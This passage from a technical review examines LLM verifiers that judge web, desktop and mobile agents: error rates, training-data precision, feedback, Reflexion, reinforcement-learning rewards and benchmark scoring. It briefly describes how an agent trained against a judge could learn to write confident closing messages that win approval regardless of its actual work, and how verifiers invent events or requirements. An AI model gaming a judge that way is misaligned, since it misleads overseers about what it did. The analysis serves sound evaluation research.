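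The errors in *AJ-Bench* suggest that interpreting evidence is harder than gathering it. Depending on the type of task, 78% to 100% of DeepSeek's errors came after it had called suitable tools, when it misread the output or drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one run, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder. The judge compared the files and correctly found that one copy of each remained outside. It considered a reading of the task that would make this a failure, but decided that the agent's interpretation was defensible. The judge's mistake was in how it interpreted the task, so every fact it cited could have passed a faithfulness check.

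Sauron's remaining errors are similar. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 criteria on which it disagreed with people, and 62 of the disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. That is encouraging for the accuracy of its citations, but the review covered only disagreements. None of the three papers measures how often the citations behind correct verdicts support the claims attached to them.

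A screenshot version of the faithfulness checker would only have to compare one claim with one image, which is easier than reviewing a whole run, but it could still misread the image. Measuring only verdicts also understates the check's value. Dropping it from Sauron cut the cost by about a third and lowered F1 by 0.03. That may be acceptable to someone who only needs the verdicts, but someone who relies on the reasons would lose the only step that tests them one by one.

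## Using a verifier's output to train, steer or score agents

The effect of a false rationale depends on how the verifier's output is used. A developer who filters runs for training may keep only the verdicts, but an agent that gets written feedback also acts on the reasons.

### Selecting runs for training

A common way to improve an agent is to collect its runs, keep those that a verifier accepts, and train a model on them. Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure with this use in mind, because precision is the share of kept runs that really succeeded.

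Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and succeeds in 47% of them, as the VisualWebArena agent of Andrade and colleagues did. Their standard verifier has a TPR of 90%, so it keeps 423 of the 470 successes. Its TNR is 47% (the match with the success rate is a coincidence), so it also keeps 281 of the 530 failures. Its precision is

$$\frac{423}{423 + 281} \approx 60\%$$

The table shows the same calculation for SGV, in which the verifier describes how such a task normally goes before it sees the run, and for the OSWorld agent, which succeeds in 22% of its runs.

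| Per 1,000 runs | Successes kept | Failures kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, standard verifier | 423 | 281 | 60% |
| VisualWebArena, SGV | 395 | 154 | 72% |
| OSWorld, standard verifier | 213 | 289 | 43% |
| OSWorld, SGV | 202 | 148 | 58% |

On VisualWebArena, SGV removes 127 failures from the training set, but also 28 successes. This is usually worthwhile, since the developer can replace the lost successes by running the agent more.

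The standard verifier catches a larger share of failures on OSWorld than on VisualWebArena, but most of the OSWorld runs it keeps are still failures because the agent succeeds much less often there. Weak agents, which most need training, therefore need a better verifier to produce data as clean as a stronger agent's.

These figures describe the training data, not an agent trained on it. Neither group trained an agent on the runs its verifiers accepted, but both warn that false approvals would do harm. Their concern is reasonable, because a model trained on the deodorant run could learn to stop at the cart.

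Precision also doesn't measure flaws in some of the real successes. The oracle passes the canvas print run, so the run counts as a good training example even though the price comparison is missing. Checking the verifier's rationale against the run would reveal that shortcut before a model learned it.

### Feedback to a running agent

Andrade and colleagues also had the verifier supervise agents while they worked. On VisualWebArena, the verifier reviews the run when the agent signals that it has finished. The run ends if the verifier accepts the work. Otherwise, the verifier writes feedback, which the software adds to the agent's prompt, and the agent continues. On OSWorld, the verifier intervenes every five steps, because early tests showed that the agent could quickly get into states that were hard to recover from.

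The table gives the share of tasks completed. The last row covers a robot arm that must insert a hook into a base and hang a tool on it.

| Tasks | Agent alone | With the standard verifier | With SGV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| OSWorld | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Robot arm | 24% | 16% | 32% |

The first two rows are averages over three runs of each benchmark. The standard verifier's one-point gain on VisualWebArena is small enough to be due to chance. Using the standard verifier took 1.5 times as many tokens as running the agent alone, and using SGV took 2.2 times as many. The pattern was similar with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash as both agent and verifier. The agent scored 36% alone, 36% with the standard verifier and 40% with SGV.

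On the robot task, the standard verifier seems to have reduced successes from 12 in 50 attempts to 8 in 50, but these samples are small. The verifier in this task only signals the controller to replan its next movements, and the controller never receives any reasons.

On VisualWebArena, the standard verifier approved flawed work on 30% of tasks, which ended those runs with no chance of a correction. With SGV, 10% of tasks went from failure to success after a correct rejection. SGV also wrongly rejected the agent's work on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent still succeeded on most of those because it could check its work and give the same answer again. Only 0.8% of tasks went from success to failure.

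The gain also depends on whether the agent can use the advice. In one run, the agent found a product that closely matched the request but wasn't the cheapest. The verifier pointed this out, and the agent went back, sorted the results and chose the right item. In another, the verifier correctly told the agent to work out the shipping cost before leaving a review, but the agent then made a series of poor moves and never recovered.

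### Why the reasons matter more in feedback

The verifier's prompt requires reasoning, a verdict and feedback, in that order, in one response. An invented event in the reasoning can therefore easily end up in the feedback, where the agent may treat it as a fact about its own run.

The toaster example from the kettle shop shows how a correct verdict could still produce misleading feedback. The agent leaves the kettle in the cart, and the verifier rejects the run because "the agent ordered a toaster". The right feedback would be to check out. Feedback based on the verifier's stated reason would lead the agent to look for a toaster order to cancel, and it might run out of steps before it bought the kettle. A developer who checked only the verdict would not notice the problem.

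Invented reasons for an approval do less harm of this kind. In the VisualWebArena setup, an approval ends the run, so the agent never acts on the reasons. If the approval is wrong, the damage comes from the verdict, because the agent loses its chance to fix the mistake.

Feedback can also be harmful even when it describes the run accurately. In the Ohio and Pennsylvania case, the verifier invented a requirement, and the agent failed while trying to meet it. Comparing the feedback with the user's request, rather than with the screenshots, would have caught the error.

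### Learning from past attempts

An agent can also use verdicts between attempts. In the Reflexion method, the agent reviews its last attempt after receiving a verdict, writes down lessons, and gets those lessons in its prompt when it tries the task again.

Andrade and colleagues ran this on VisualWebArena with verdicts from the oracle, SGV and the standard verifier. The agent's success rate rose by up to 21 points after three rounds with the oracle, and by up to 10.4 points with SGV. With the standard verifier, it improved very little and soon levelled off.

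In this experiment, the agent received only the verifier's label, such as "FAILURE", and had to work out the reasons itself, so the verifier's rationale can't explain the differences. The oracle's result also shows how useful a label alone can be when it is correct.

A wrong label can still produce ungrounded reasons, because the label determines whether the agent is prompted to explain a success or a failure. An agent that left a deodorant in the cart and got the label "SUCCESS" would have to explain a purchase it never made. It might then record "add the first result to the cart" as a lesson. Andrade and colleagues note that agents tend to agree blindly with their earlier attempts. Partly to counter this, they have the agent give possible reasons before it writes the lessons.

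Giving the agent the verifier's rationale as well might help it find the real mistake, or might point it to one the verifier invented. The experiment doesn't test this.

### Rewards for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries tasks repeatedly, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS on the easier tasks in AndroidWorld. They compared rewards from the benchmark's own rules with rewards from one judge design run on three models, and kept everything else about the training the same.

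The agent made eight attempts at each task, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 or 0. The training method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same task and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all eight attempts fail and the judge wrongly approves one, only that attempt has an above-average reward, so training reinforces it. If the judge approves all eight, their rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from them.

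The rules also scored the trained agents. In the table, accuracy is agreement with human labels on AndroidWorld runs, and "best" is the highest score of any checkpoint saved during training.

| Source of rewards | Accuracy | Easy tasks, best | All tasks, best | All tasks, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
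| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

More accurate judges produced better agents. The agent trained with the rules had an unfair advantage because it was later scored with the same rules, so its result is best read as an upper limit.

The GPT-5.2 and Qwen judges were equally accurate but made different mistakes. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7% and Qwen 80.2%, so a larger share of Qwen's rewards went to failed attempts. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 scored 2.7 points higher on the easy tasks than the one trained with Qwen, which fits the idea that false approvals do more harm in training than false rejections. But the two agents tied on the full set at the end of training, and Wang, Gu and colleagues call the comparison suggestive.

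Each full-set score averages three seeds, or 348 test attempts. According to the paper, variation between seeds was moderate, and the order of the four conditions held for most seeds and checkpoints. If the attempts are independent, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 1.5-point gap between the two best scores for GPT-5.2 and Qwen could easily be chance. The seeds reflect only variation in testing. The reported computing time implies a single training run per reward source, and a second run might have given different scores.

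The rewards in this experiment contained no text, so the agent never received the judge's reasons. Ungrounded reasoning could still affect training if it led the judge to approve failed attempts. An agent might also learn to produce whatever wins approval. For example, if a judge approves attempts because of their closing messages, training could reward confident messages regardless of how well the agent did the work. The judges here received screenshots and actions but none of the agent's reasoning, which limits this particular risk.

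### Scoring agents

A verifier scores an agent on a benchmark by the share of runs it accepts. Lù and colleagues compared a GPT-4o judge's scores with the success rates found by human experts and by the benchmarks' rules. Each cell below gives the percentages from the experts, the judge and the rules, in that order.

| Agent | VisualWebArena | WebArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3 / 34.8 / 23.9 | 55.1 / 64.1 / 30.8 | 18.4 / 20.7 / 8.1 |
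| GPT-4o | 35.9 / 47.8 / 17.4 | 42.3 / 50.0 / 25.6 | 18.4 / 11.5 / 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 21.7 / 34.8 / 17.4 | 33.3 / 52.6 / 29.5 | 13.8 / 14.9 / 11.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | not run | 22.4 / 27.6 / 18.4 | 9.2 / 5.8 / 3.5 |

The judge's scores are too high in nine of the eleven cases, and the rules' scores are too low in all of them. The size of the error varies between agents, which can change their ranking. On WebArena, the experts scored the GPT-4o agent 9 points above the Qwen agent, but the judge's scores are 8 points too high for GPT-4o and 19 too high for Qwen, which puts Qwen ahead. The percentages imply about 78 tasks, so Qwen's lead under the judge is only two tasks, but the rules also put Qwen ahead.

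The score that a verifier reports follows from its error rates and the agent's true success rate $s$:

$$\hat{s} = TPR \cdot s + (1 - TNR)(1 - s)$$

The VisualWebArena agent succeeds 47% of the time, but Andrade and colleagues' standard verifier puts its success rate at about 70%, and SGV puts it at about 55%.

Someone who knows the error rates can solve for the true success rate:

$$s = \frac{\hat{s} + TNR - 1}{TPR + TNR - 1}$$

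This correction recovers the 47%, but only with error rates measured on the same agent. On runs by a weaker agent built on GPT-4o, the same verifier had a true positive rate of 80% and a true negative rate of 63%. Using those rates to correct the reported 70% gives about 78%, which is further from the true 47% than the uncorrected score.

A judge with high precision can still be bad at scoring agents. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of judging method and model on 24 sets of runs, one for each pairing of agent and benchmark. Across the 30 judges, precision had no correlation with how well a judge reproduced the human ranking, while F1 had a rank correlation of 0.90. One GPT-5-mini judge had a precision of 92% but accepted only 64% of successes, and its estimates of success rates were off by 16 percentage points on average. A Gemini 3 Flash judge had a lower precision of 89%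 but accepted 92% of successes, and its estimates were off by only 4 points.

### Matching the checks to the use

All of these experiments compared verifiers whose verdicts differed in quality. None kept the verdicts fixed and changed only the reasons, so the results don't show how much harm ungrounded reasons do by themselves. A natural way to measure this would be with live feedback on runs that the verifier correctly rejected. Researchers could give some agents accurate feedback and others feedback with an invented event, then compare how many finish the task.

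The studies also don't compare different checks for the same use. The recommendations below are therefore a judgment from the evidence.

| Use | Checks to put first |
|---|---|
| Selecting runs for training | Measure both error rates on the current agent's runs and calculate the precision. In a sample of accepted runs, check the claims on which success depends. |
| Feedback to a running agent | Check each factual claim in a rejection against the run, and each demand against the user's request, before the agent receives them. |
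| Learning from past attempts | Measure both error rates, then check the agent's own lessons against the run. |
| Reinforcement learning | Test the verifier on pairs of clean and faulty runs, and repeat the test as the agent changes. Keep some tasks with scripted checks for evaluation. |
| Scoring agents | Label a random sample of each agent's runs by hand and measure the verifier's two error rates separately for each agent. |

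Individual rationales are most worth checking when an agent receives them as feedback, because a single false claim can misdirect a run. If the agent is waiting for an answer, a model will have to do the checking. When the model can't confirm a claim, it could drop the claim from the feedback and list the requirement that still lacks evidence.

Checking every rationale by hand is unrealistic in reinforcement learning, where a single training run can use thousands of verdicts (up to 4,800 in the mobile study). False approvals deserve the most attention, even if reducing them means rejecting some good attempts. But a verifier that rejects nearly everything gives the agent almost nothing to learn from.

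Scoring agents requires a verifier that rarely passes failed runs or fails successful ones, and whose error rates are similar across agents. The verifier's reasons for individual verdicts matter less for the score, but they do matter when a developer reads them to find out why an agent failed.
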